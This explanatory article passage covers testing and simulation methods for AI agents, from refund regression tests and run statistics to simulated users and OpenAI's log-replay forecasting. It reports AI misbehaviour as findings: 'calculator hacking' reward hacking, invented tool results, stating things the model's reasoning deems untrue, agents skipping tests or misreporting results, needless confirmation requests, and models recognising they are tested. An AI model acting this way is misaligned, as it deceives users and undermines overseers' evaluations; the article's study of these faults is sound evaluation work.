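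The tests need to include cases in which no money went out, because otherwise an agent that never retries a refund would look perfect. A false claim from the customer that the money has arrived is also a useful test, because the agent should rely on the ledger instead.

These choices give 96 combinations, or 4,800 runs at 50 runs each. With a suitable design, 16 scenarios can cover every pair of values, though they may miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values combine. The family's failure rate does not estimate the live rate, because hour-long outages may make up a quarter of the scenarios but be very rare in practice. Developers should keep some variants as held-out tests, since repeated tuning against the same cases makes a pass less informative.

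*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes mutation testing, a way to check the tests themselves. Developers deliberately damage the agent, for instance by deleting an instruction, and see whether the tests detect the damage. At the shop, they could restore the vague timeout message. If every test in the family still passes, the family isn't testing the fix.

Wang, He and colleagues also propose that reviewers check permission to use the data, remove identifying details and assess the supposed cause before an incident becomes a shared test. In the refund test, a random order number will work as well as the customer's real one.

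### Testing when results vary between runs

Before the fix, the agent paid twice in 12 of 50 simulated runs. With the clearer timeout message, it did so in 2 of 50. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the fix had no effect.

The two sets contain 14 failures in 100 runs. If the fix did nothing, those failures should be scattered at random between the sets. The probability that exactly k of them fall in the first 50 runs is:

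C(50, k) × C(50, 14 − k) ÷ C(100, 14)

Here C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. Adding the probabilities for k = 12, 13 and 14 gives about 0.0038. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to 0.0076. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, which is good evidence that the fix helped.

With 2 failures in 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the new failure rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so the result isn't evidence that the problem has gone. The shop still needs a payment service that recognises repeated requests. The test is valid only if the runs are independent and both versions face the same mix of scenarios. Developers should alternate runs of the two versions in case the provider changes the model partway through.

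A useful fix can look ineffective when it is tested on only a few runs. If the old version fails in 2 of 10 runs and the new one in none of 10, the same test gives a p-value of 0.47. Bhardwaj therefore allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", alongside pass and fail. An agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is at or above the required level, and fails if the whole interval is below it. With a required rate of 85%, 45 successes in 50 runs are inconclusive, because the interval extends down to about 79%. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the agent just passes.

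When comparing versions, Bhardwaj counts a drop as a regression only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Bhardwaj's formula requires about 215 runs of each version to detect a fall from 90% to 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall. False alarms become more likely as more scenarios are tested. With 20 independent scenarios and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, so AgentAssay applies a stricter threshold when it tests several scenarios together.

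Developers can often save runs by stopping once the evidence is clear. AgentAssay uses the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose developers want to distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% rate, with the same error limits as before. After each run, they add the logarithm of how much likelier the result would be at 80% than at 90%:

- Each success adds ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9), or −0.118.
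- Each failure adds ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1), or 0.693.

The agent passes when the total reaches −2.25 and fails when it reaches 2.89. Twenty straight successes are enough to pass, but an agent with a true success rate of 90% needs about 54 runs on average. The shop would set a higher standard for payments, where distinguishing a 99% success rate from 97% would take at least 111 straight successes.

In Bhardwaj's experiments with four models on shopping, customer-support and coding tasks, sequential testing cut the number of runs per check from 100 to 22. The average cost fell by 78%, from 28.7 cents to 6.4 cents. These results show how quickly the method can clear a reliable agent, but they don't measure how well it catches a faulty one, because every run passed and the experiments included no deliberately introduced regressions.

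AgentAssay also reduces each trace to a "fingerprint" of numbers, such as tool use, length and cost, and compares the fingerprints of two versions. Bhardwaj reports that this detected behavioural changes 86% of the time, while pass/fail tests detected none. The success rate never changed, so there was no difference for pass/fail tests to detect, and the changes in the fingerprints may have been harmless. The reported 100% saving for the full system comes from analysing stored traces without running the agent. Such analysis can show whether old runs broke a new rule, but, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, detecting a regression in a new version requires new runs.

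### Keeping the test and checking what it misses

Before adding the refund scenarios to their regression tests, developers should confirm that the old version fails them and the fixed version passes. In *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks*, Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that many plausible tests don't meet this standard. Their system searches the history of software projects for a change that introduced a bug and a later change that fixed it. It then runs the tests altered in the fix on the buggy and fixed versions, each in an environment suited to its age. AI agents set up these environments but may not edit the program under test or the tests' expected results. The system then repeats the runs in fresh environments, and a model reviews whether the code changes explain the difference in results.

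Of 522 candidates from 11 Python projects, 172 were accepted. The largest group of rejects, 141, did not fail on the supposedly faulty version, and another 48 failed on the fixed one. In 64 cases, the agents broke the rules, for instance by changing the program, skipping tests or misreporting results. Automated processing cost about one dollar per accepted case, not counting the rejected candidates.

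A bug that Shi and colleagues describe in Checkmk, a program that monitors computer systems, shows why it matters to compare a test's results on the faulty and fixed versions. A code change made the program treat missing information about a network link as real, so it reported the link as down. Shi and colleagues carried five tests back to the faulty version, but only one exposed the bug. The other four passed on both versions. For ordinary software like this, one failure on the faulty version and one pass on the fixed version may be enough, but an agent usually needs repeated runs of both.

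Even good regression tests check only what their pass conditions measure. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent, all using the same language model. Each release attempted 50 real bug-fixing tasks twice. The share of tasks solved varied between 23% and 39% with no significant upward trend, while token use rose significantly.

In one release, token use per task rose by 52%, from about 217,000 to 330,000, while the share of tasks solved stayed at 26%. Developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the program presented tool results to the model. Another release raised token use by 131% but also raised the share of tasks solved from 26% to 33%, so some users may have found it worth the extra tokens. Both releases passed all the project's automated checks. The project had more than 300 tests, but none measured the agent's performance on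 realistic tasks or limited its token use. The study covers one agent and one model, so other projects may fare better.

The refund fix could go wrong in the same way. If the new instructions make the agent check the payment status before every message, customers will wait longer and each conversation will cost more, but every double-payment test will still pass. Developers can catch this by recording the time, tokens and tool calls for each run and limiting how much they can increase.

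## How closely does simulation match live behaviour?

The shop tests for the double refund with a simulated customer and a dummy payment service. If the fixed agent passes 48 of 50 simulated runs, the shop still doesn't know what real customers will experience. Developers can judge a simulation by four standards, and it may do well on one and badly on another.

### Four standards for a simulation

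| Standard | What developers compare |
|---|---|
| Realistic appearance | Simulated and live conversations, side by side |
| Accurate rates | The share of runs that fail in simulation and in live use |
| Correct ranking | The order of several versions, from best to worst |
| Useful changes | Real users' results with and without a change that simulation suggested |

Realistic transcripts don't guarantee an accurate failure rate, because simulated customers can write exactly like real ones and still never have two orders.

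Nearly accurate failure rates don't guarantee a correct ranking either. Suppose version A fails in 10% of live conversations and version B in 12%. If a simulation gives 12% for A and 10% for B, each rate is only two points off, but B wrongly ranks as the better version. Simulated rates of 20% and 24% would be double the live ones but would still rank A first.

A simulation might also rank last year's versions of the agent correctly because they differed mainly in how well they followed the refund policy, which the simulation represents well. If developers then make the agent more abrupt to save time, and simulated customers don't mind abruptness, the change will look like an improvement. A crude simulation can still lead to a useful change. If it reveals that the agent sends the payment service a wrongly named field, fixing the field will help real customers even if the simulated ones sound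 stilted.

### Simulated users and 451 real people

In tau-bench, a widely used benchmark, an agent handles airline and retail customer service while a language model plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the same customers and compared them with 31 simulated users on 165 tasks, using the same agent throughout. Three separate groups of people covered every task, so the researchers could also compare people with each other.

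Their User-Sim Index runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four cover behaviour: communication style, how users give information, how they handle clarification, and how they react to errors. To compare a habit such as politeness, the researchers double the smaller of the human and simulated figures, divide by the sum of the two, and multiply by 100. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, so the score is 100 × (2 × 15.3) ÷ (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The fifth score compares the agent's success with simulated and real users on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that simulated and real users gave the agent afterwards.

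The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on average, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. DeepSeek's scores ranged from 45.1 for communication style to 88 for the agent's success rates.

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to simulated users being too cooperative. In a task about returning an air purifier, the real person typed little more than a name and postcode, couldn't identify the order, and took eight turns. The simulated customer answered in full sentences, confirmed everything, and finished in three. When the agent opened the wrong flight reservation in another task, the person bluntly repeated that it was wrong, while the simulated user apologised and suggested an alternative. An agent has fewer chances to fail when the customer volunteers information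 and works around its mistakes.

That explanation is plausible, though the researchers didn't test it by changing one habit at a time. They did try prompting a simulated user to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

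The human figures have limits too, because the participants lived in the United States and were playing assigned roles. They also often disagreed with the benchmark's automatic check, judging the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures. The 63.6% figure can therefore be fairly compared with results from simulated users, but it is a poor estimate of how many people got what they wanted.

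Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate with simulated users was higher than with real people on some tasks and lower on others. They chose 18 retail tasks, three for each possible number of successes in five simulated runs. The simulated success rate was therefore 50% overall, and the rate with American participants was 45.2%. These averages are close only because larger errors cancelled out. Across the six groups of tasks, the two rates differed by about 15 points on average. With people, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated rate was 60%, and 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation. Some of that last gap probably comes from the selection of tasks, since an agent can fail five times in a row by chance on a task it sometimes completes.

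The match also depended on who the users were. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent also succeeded less often. A team that checks its simulation against only one group could miss this difference.

Even the choice of model to play the customer affects an agent's success rate. Seshadri and colleagues tested the same agent on all 115 retail tasks with four different simulated users, and its success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A team that updates its simulator between two tests could easily mistake the simulator's effect for an improvement in the agent.

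### Customers who can decide not to buy

People who play an assigned role can't really lose interest in the task. Chen (2026) avoided this problem in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* by studying 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents acting for their adult children. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment.

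Chen stopped each of 374 conversations at up to three points and gave a language model the customer's profile and the real conversation so far. The model wrote the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

Simulated messages were too keen by an average of 0.09 points for customers who eventually bought and 0.40 points for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of messages and considered a purchase in 21.9%, compared with 13.5% and 40.1% for simulated non-buyers. In one example, the real customer replied "Busy", while the simulated one asked the price.

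Telling the simulator it could act uninterested or impatient cut the error for non-buyers to about 0.10 points. But it made eventual buyers 0.19 points too reluctant, so the difference between the groups barely changed. Chen concludes that the simulator learned to simulate a loss of interest but not which customers should show it.

That conclusion goes too far, because even a perfect simulator would show some difference. Suppose ten customers have had identical conversations so far. Five now reply "busy" and leave, and five ask the price and buy. A perfect simulator would reply "busy" half the time and buy half the time. It would buy too often when simulating the five who left and too rarely when simulating the five who bought, because nothing in the conversations so far distinguishes the two groups.

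The reactions to sales pitches are stronger evidence because they don't depend on splitting customers by what they did later. After a pitch, 45.3% of real customers considered buying, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. A team that chose its sales tactics using these simulated customers would probably make the agent pitch too often. The study covers one service and only the next message in each conversation, but the same problem could affect refunds, where a simulated customer who never gives up would make a slow agent look better than it is.

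### The range of users' behaviour

A simulator can match the average user and still leave out whole groups of users. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps using 5,000 real conversations about coding and writing. They gave 24 simulated users the same goals as the real ones. A language model described each user's behaviour under six headings, including how they made requests and responded to the assistant. Software then sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters, and the researchers compared the share of real and simulated users in each.

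The differences reported here are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are zero when two distributions are identical. Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The closest simulated users differed from real ones by 0.246 for coding and 0.411 for writing. The 0.411 came from a model whose developers had trained it on conversations from the same collection, and the lowest writing figure from a model without that training was 0.466.

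The simulators may account for somewhat less than the full size of these gaps. The simulated users talked to a newer assistant than the real users did, and real users might also have behaved differently with the newer assistant.

The method separates live behaviour that a simulator fails to reproduce from simulated behaviour that rarely or never occurs live. If the shop's simulator never produces customers who send one-word replies, failures with those customers will go untested, but if it produces customers who send very long messages, developers may spend time on failures that rarely happen.

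Combining two simulators that behave differently matched real users more closely than using either alone. But Mehri and colleagues also found that most simulators behave alike, so adding more may help little. *Wrong Together* (2026) warns that simulators can agree because they share a bias, and that developers must check any correction against human data.

### Good rankings with inaccurate rates

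In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) found that their simulation ranked eight versions of a robot's control software accurately but predicted lower success rates than real robots achieved. They used a video model to generate what the robot's cameras would see as it moved, tested the versions in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and then repeated the tests on real robots.

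*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found the opposite error in two other video simulators, which made tasks easier than they were in reality. Developers therefore cannot apply a standard correction to simulated results.

Simulated rankings can closely match live ones. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between its simulated scores and a leaderboard based on real robots. But a high correlation is easier to achieve when some versions are much better than others, and a team deciding on a release must often choose between two that are nearly equal. *GAUGE* (2026) tested customer-service agents and found that overall rankings were good but the order of close candidates was unreliable. It also found that users' approval was unrelated to whether the agent completed the task. A model grader can therefore match people's judgments of which conversations are pleasant and still favour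 the agent that completes fewer tasks.

Developers may also want to know how much a change will help. *UserArena* (2026) had eight simulators repeat a live A/B test of two ways to rank products in an online shop. All eight favoured the same method as real shoppers, but their estimates of the effect on clicks ranged from 0.4% to 215% of the real effect. The closest estimate was 71%, and GPT-6-Sol, one of the newer models, gave 158%.

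Correctly predicting the direction of an effect in one A/B test is weak evidence that a simulator will usually do so. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) compared simulated and live results more broadly, using 55 past A/B tests on a food recommendation platform. Its simulated users received only information from before each test, and their results correlated more strongly with the live results than the rival simulators' results did.

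### Four versions of a bank's agent

Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, checked a simulation against all four standards to some degree. They studied an agent that answers questions about card deliveries for Nubank, a digital bank with customers in Brazil. Nubank had already released four versions of the agent, so the researchers could compare simulated results with live ones.

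They used Snowglobe, a commercial simulator that creates customers with different needs and ways of writing. When the agent calls a tool that could change an account, the simulator generates a suitable reply. These replies don't come from a database, but Snowglobe is designed to keep them consistent within each conversation. OpenAI also uses simulated tools to test unreleased agents.

For each version, the researchers compared 1,000 live conversations with 250 simulated ones. They had configured the simulator using a separate set of live conversations. A model grader applied five pass/fail checks to every conversation, such as whether the agent had verified the customer's input and answered concisely. The table gives the average failure rate over the five checks. Its last column gives the rate for a simpler simulation, in which one language model played the customer and another simulated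 the tool results.

| Version | Live | Snowglobe | Simpler simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe correctly identified version 4 as the best and version 2 as the worst, but it swapped the middle two. Live, version 3 beat version 1 by 4.5 points. In simulation, version 1 was ahead by less than a point, which is within the margin of error.

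The Pearson correlation between Snowglobe's scores and the live ones was 0.74, where 1 would mean the scores rose together in a straight line. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings, was 0.67. Snowglobe ranked five of the six possible pairs of the four versions in the right order and one in the wrong order, which gives (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random ordering of four versions would do at least as well one time in six.

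Both simulations estimated failure rates with an average error of 5.7 points. But the simpler one ranked the best version last, and its correlation with the live scores was −0.09. Snowglobe's overall average of 38.2% was also misleadingly close to the live 37.6%, because it overstated version 2's failures by 12 points and understated version 1's by 8.

Simulated customers wrote much more than live customers, with a median of 111 words in total compared with 19. They also sent a median of six messages instead of three, and a quarter of them reached the simulator's limit of eight messages.

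Seven experts from the bank's field then tried to tell 50 live conversations from 50 simulated ones, all from version 4. They correctly identified 42 of the live conversations and 35 of the simulated ones, or 77% overall, compared with about 50% for guessing. The simulated conversations were often recognisable, but the best and worst versions could still be identified from the simulation.

### Did the changes help real customers?

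Nubank next used simulation to develop a broader agent that handles other card requests as well as deliveries. Developers simulated five versions and measured how often each one transferred a customer to an employee unnecessarily. The rate was 22.4% for the first version and 16.0% for the last. Two manual revisions in between raised it to 34.0%, but the developers found this in simulation before any customer used them.

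The bank then compared the new agent with the old delivery agent in a live A/B test. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 4.90 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 5.71). The net promoter score (the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would criticise it) rose by 36.69 points (95% confidence interval 32.81 to 40.57).

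A second A/B test changed the language model inside the new agent. Developers had simulated 29 configurations in more than 16,000 conversations and chosen the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. It did well on several checks but failed the information-retrieval check in 35.2% of simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. The developers revised its instructions to reduce those failures before the live test. In that test, completion without a human rose by 8.82 points (interval 7.95 to 9.69). The net promoter score changed by −1.21 points (interval −3.97 to 1.55), so there was no clear effect on satisfaction.

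These are large improvements for real customers, but neither test isolates what simulation contributed. The first compared agents of different scope, so customers may have preferred the new one because it could handle more requests. The second shows that the new configuration was better than the old one, but developers might have found an equally good configuration without simulation. Two of the sixteen authors work for Guardrails AI, which sells Snowglobe, and the rest work for Nubank.

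To measure simulation's contribution, a company could give two teams the same agent and the same amount of time, but give only one team a simulator. It could also release a few low-risk candidates that simulation had rejected, to see whether the rejections were right. Nubank produced a new version every 21.2 days without simulation and every 4.4 days with it, but these figures come from two different agents, and the developers had more experience by the time they built the second.

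Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation doesn't test the bank's own systems, including their delays, stored data and side effects, so it could miss a fault like the double refund.

### Correcting simulated results with live ones

Developers can use a small number of live results to correct a large number of simulated ones. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated cases. The shop also has 200 cases that it observed live and then simulated with the same request and account. The agent succeeds in 88% of these in simulation and 80% live.

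The true live rate equals the true simulated rate plus the average difference between live and simulated results. The 10,000 cases give a precise estimate of the simulated rate, and the 200 pairs give an estimate of the difference:

90% + (80% − 88%) = 82%

The same sum is equivalent to 80% + (90% − 88%). The simulation did slightly worse on the 200 paired cases than on the full set, which suggests the paired cases were a little harder than usual. The correction therefore raises the live result by two points.

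How much this helps depends on how often a case has the same outcome in simulation and in live use. Suppose 20 of the 200 cases succeed only in simulation and 4 succeed only live. The variance of the difference is 24 ÷ 200 − 0.08², or 0.1136. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.4 points. The 10,000 simulated cases add almost nothing to that error, so the 95% interval is 82% plus or minus 4.7 points. The 200 live results alone would give 80% plus or minus 5.5 points, and the shop would need about 275 live results to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

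If the simulation had the same averages but its results were unrelated to what happened in individual cases, the margin would grow to 7.2 points and the shop would do better to ignore the simulation.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a related method for driving that gives less weight to the simulation when it is less informative. If ρ is the correlation between live and simulated results, n the number of pairs and k the number of extra simulated cases, the best weight multiplies the variance of the live-only estimate by:

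1 − ρ² × k ÷ (k + n)

In the shop's example, the correlation ρ is about 0.58, so the variance falls by about a third. The best weight is about 0.7, which reduces the two-point adjustment to 1.4 points and gives an estimate of 81.4%. Even unlimited simulation could not reduce the variance by more than ρ², or 34%. For 200 pairs to give as precise an estimate as 1,000 live results, the correlation would have to be about 0.9 or higher.

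Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up objects, using 60 paired trials and hundreds of extra simulated ones. When the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72, the method needed over 25% fewer real trials for the same precision. At 0.59, it needed over 20% fewer. In a third experiment, the correlation was about −0.05 and the method did not reduce the number of real trials needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same approach to fine robotic handling, with the cases for real trials chosen at random.

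The correction is valid only under certain conditions:

- The paired cases are a random sample of the same population as the other simulated cases. If the shop pairs only conversations that customers complained about, it will measure the wrong difference.
- That population matches live use. A family of scenarios in which a quarter of outages last an hour does not.
- The live results are correct. If a model grader misses live failures, the corrected estimate will miss them too.
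- Developers have not tuned the simulator on the paired cases, which would make its error look too small.
- The agent and the simulator stay the same throughout.

The first condition can be hard to meet. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects but needed many more for the extra simulations, so they took 3D models from an existing collection and removed the ones that didn't resemble the real objects. The two sets were similar, but they were not random samples from the same population.

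For the refund agent, pairs also require live conversations with the version that the shop wants to assess, so the correction can improve an estimate only after a limited release. Reusing an old version's correction is risky. In Nubank's figures, Snowglobe understated version 1's failure rate by about 8 points. Adding that difference to version 2's simulated rate would have raised it from 56% to 63%, when the live rate was 44%.

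## Can recorded conversations predict how a new model will behave?

Before a release, developers have recorded conversations with the previous version but no live results from the new one. In June 2026, OpenAI described Deployment Simulation, a form of log replay that uses recorded conversations to forecast how often a new chat model will misbehave. After the release, developers can compare the forecasts with what the model did.

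### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Developers draw a random sample of users' messages from recent live conversations. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to live use.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has named yet.
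4. Developers add any new kinds to their list and settle the instructions that a model grader will follow for each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, the same graders label a sample of its live replies, and developers compare the two rates.

Suppose a grader flags 30 of 100,000 simulated replies from the refund agent for promising a refund that the agent never requested. The forecast is then 30 per 100,000 live replies. Using the same grader on the live replies makes the comparison fair, but both measured rates could still be wrong. If the grader misses half the false promises in both sets, the forecast could match the measured live rate exactly even though the true rate is twice as high.

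Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the successive models GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those.

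The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. For these nine, the graders also read the model's private reasoning.

### Will a fault become more or less common?

OpenAI already compared models using difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared this method with simulation on nine kinds of forbidden content across three changes of model, for 27 cases in total. In 13 of them, the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

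Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. None of the four models produced any in that test, so it could not rank them and showed no change each time. In live use, the rate varied between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies.

In the other 14 cases, where live rates changed less, simulation predicted the direction correctly 8 times and the difficult prompts did so 9 times. Neither is much better than chance. Small changes matter less, but developers don't know before a release which changes will be small.

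Simulation also forecasts the rate itself. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between forecast and live rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But even a forecast of no change would correlate well with the live rates, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, and the common ones tend to stay common.

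### Reusing the previous model's rates

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would predict a new model's behaviour better than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The hypothesis failed. For GPT-5.4, simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66).

The table gives six of the 20, in flagged replies per 100,000. Simulation was closer in the first three rows, and the old rate was closer in the last three.

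| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

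If p is the forecast share of faulty replies and q is the live share, the score for each kind is:

−[q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

Lower scores are better, and a forecast that equals the live share gets the lowest possible score. Common faults affect the average most. Simulation lost the most on untrue facts and gained the most on tool results, and these two differences almost cancelled out. Calculator hacking accounts for most of simulation's remaining deficit.

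In the full set of published rates, simulation's median error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of about 1.5, and reusing GPT-5.2's rates gave roughly the same median error.

Simulation can forecast a change in how often a fault occurs, which the old rate cannot do. Nobody looking only at GPT-5.2's live record would have expected invented tool results to triple, but simulation forecast the new rate almost exactly. Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better on the larger changes, which matter most. It was closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 faults whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. This comparison is weaker evidence for simulation, because the old rate was by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 for all 11 faults.

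The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before they looked at the live results. After seeing those results, they found and corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods.

These changes affected a second hypothesis, that simulation would forecast rates better than the difficult prompts did. The p-value was 0.13 for the March forecasts and 0.006 for the April ones. After the corrections it was 0.047, with simulation closer for six of nine kinds of content. Williams and colleagues say that this last result should not count as confirmation. The March forecasts, the only ones that could have informed the release, did not clearly beat either alternative.

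### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a fault that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues classify this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1 on conversations recorded with GPT-5, their audit found the fault. They could not have found it by reading GPT-5's own replies, because the behaviour was new. This is the best evidence that replay can expose unforeseen faults before release, but it is a single case and the fault was fairly common. It was also the only significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT that the researchers knew of in the period. They found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's live conversations, though this assumes their audit catches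 anything that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations.

The worst forecast was for the same fault. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Developers who compared the forecast with GPT-5.2's live rate of 11.0 would have concluded that the fault was disappearing, when its rate actually more than tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

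### An unrealistic environment or changed conversations?

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the live one, or because users' conversations change after the release. To measure these effects separately, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations recorded during its own live use. If the simulated environment matched the live one perfectly, these replies would contain faults at the live rate, so any difference comes from the environment. The researchers then compared the fault rate in these replies with the rate when GPT-5.4 replied to the older conversations from GPT-5.2. The model and the simulated environment were the same for both sets of replies, so any difference between these two rates comes from the conversations.

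The two errors multiply:

live rate ÷ forecast = (live rate ÷ rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations ÷ rate on old conversations)

Sometimes they partly cancel, for example when the environment halves a rate and the old conversations raise it by half.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, that means the environment alone must have made the forecast too low by a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software than ChatGPT runs on, and they have since corrected this.

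This finding is encouraging for the method, because engineers can improve an environment but can't record future conversations. But it comes from a series of similar models. A model with new tools may get requests that its predecessor never did, and old conversations would then predict the new model's behavior much less well.

Fault rates changed from week to week even while the same model was in use. The rate of a typical fault varied more while a model was in use than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI also changed the models' instructions. The researchers had drawn conversations from a long period to cover more situations, but they now think the most recent conversations would have worked better.

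They also simulated only one reply per conversation. In early trials, adding more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. One reply may be enough for harassment, which a grader can recognise in a single message, but the refund agent's double payment requires at least two requests with a timeout between them.

### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does with real users. Williams and colleagues used three measures to see whether replayed conversations avoid this problem. First, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each full record and classified it as live use or a test. Second, a monitoring model checked whether GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Third, a monitor looked for reasoning about how people would grade or oversee the model.

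| Conversations or tasks | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated from live conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.1% |

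The classifier relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The live conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. A new model has to continue conversations begun by an older model, and it might notice the difference in style. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some reason for concern. When GPT-6 Astra, released that September, continued recorded coding tasks, its reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% for the original runs. Several models had produced the original runs, so the increase may come from Astra itself rather than from anything artificial in the simulation.

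Astra recognised purpose-built tests far more often. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs that Astra was aware of being tested in 50.6% of its runs at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. The institute could not yet tell how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

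If models recognize purpose-built tests this often, replaying recorded conversations becomes more valuable, but developers need to measure the recognition rate for every new model rather than rely on GPT-5.2's 5%.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each can depend on files or services that have changed since the recording. To test whether replay would still work, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5, then unreleased, redid the final turn of each task. Another model simulated the tools' responses, so GPT-5.5 could not damage any live system.

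The researchers gave the model that simulated the tools four kinds of help:

- The record of the original run. An identical call can then get an identical response, and a temporary outage can happen again.
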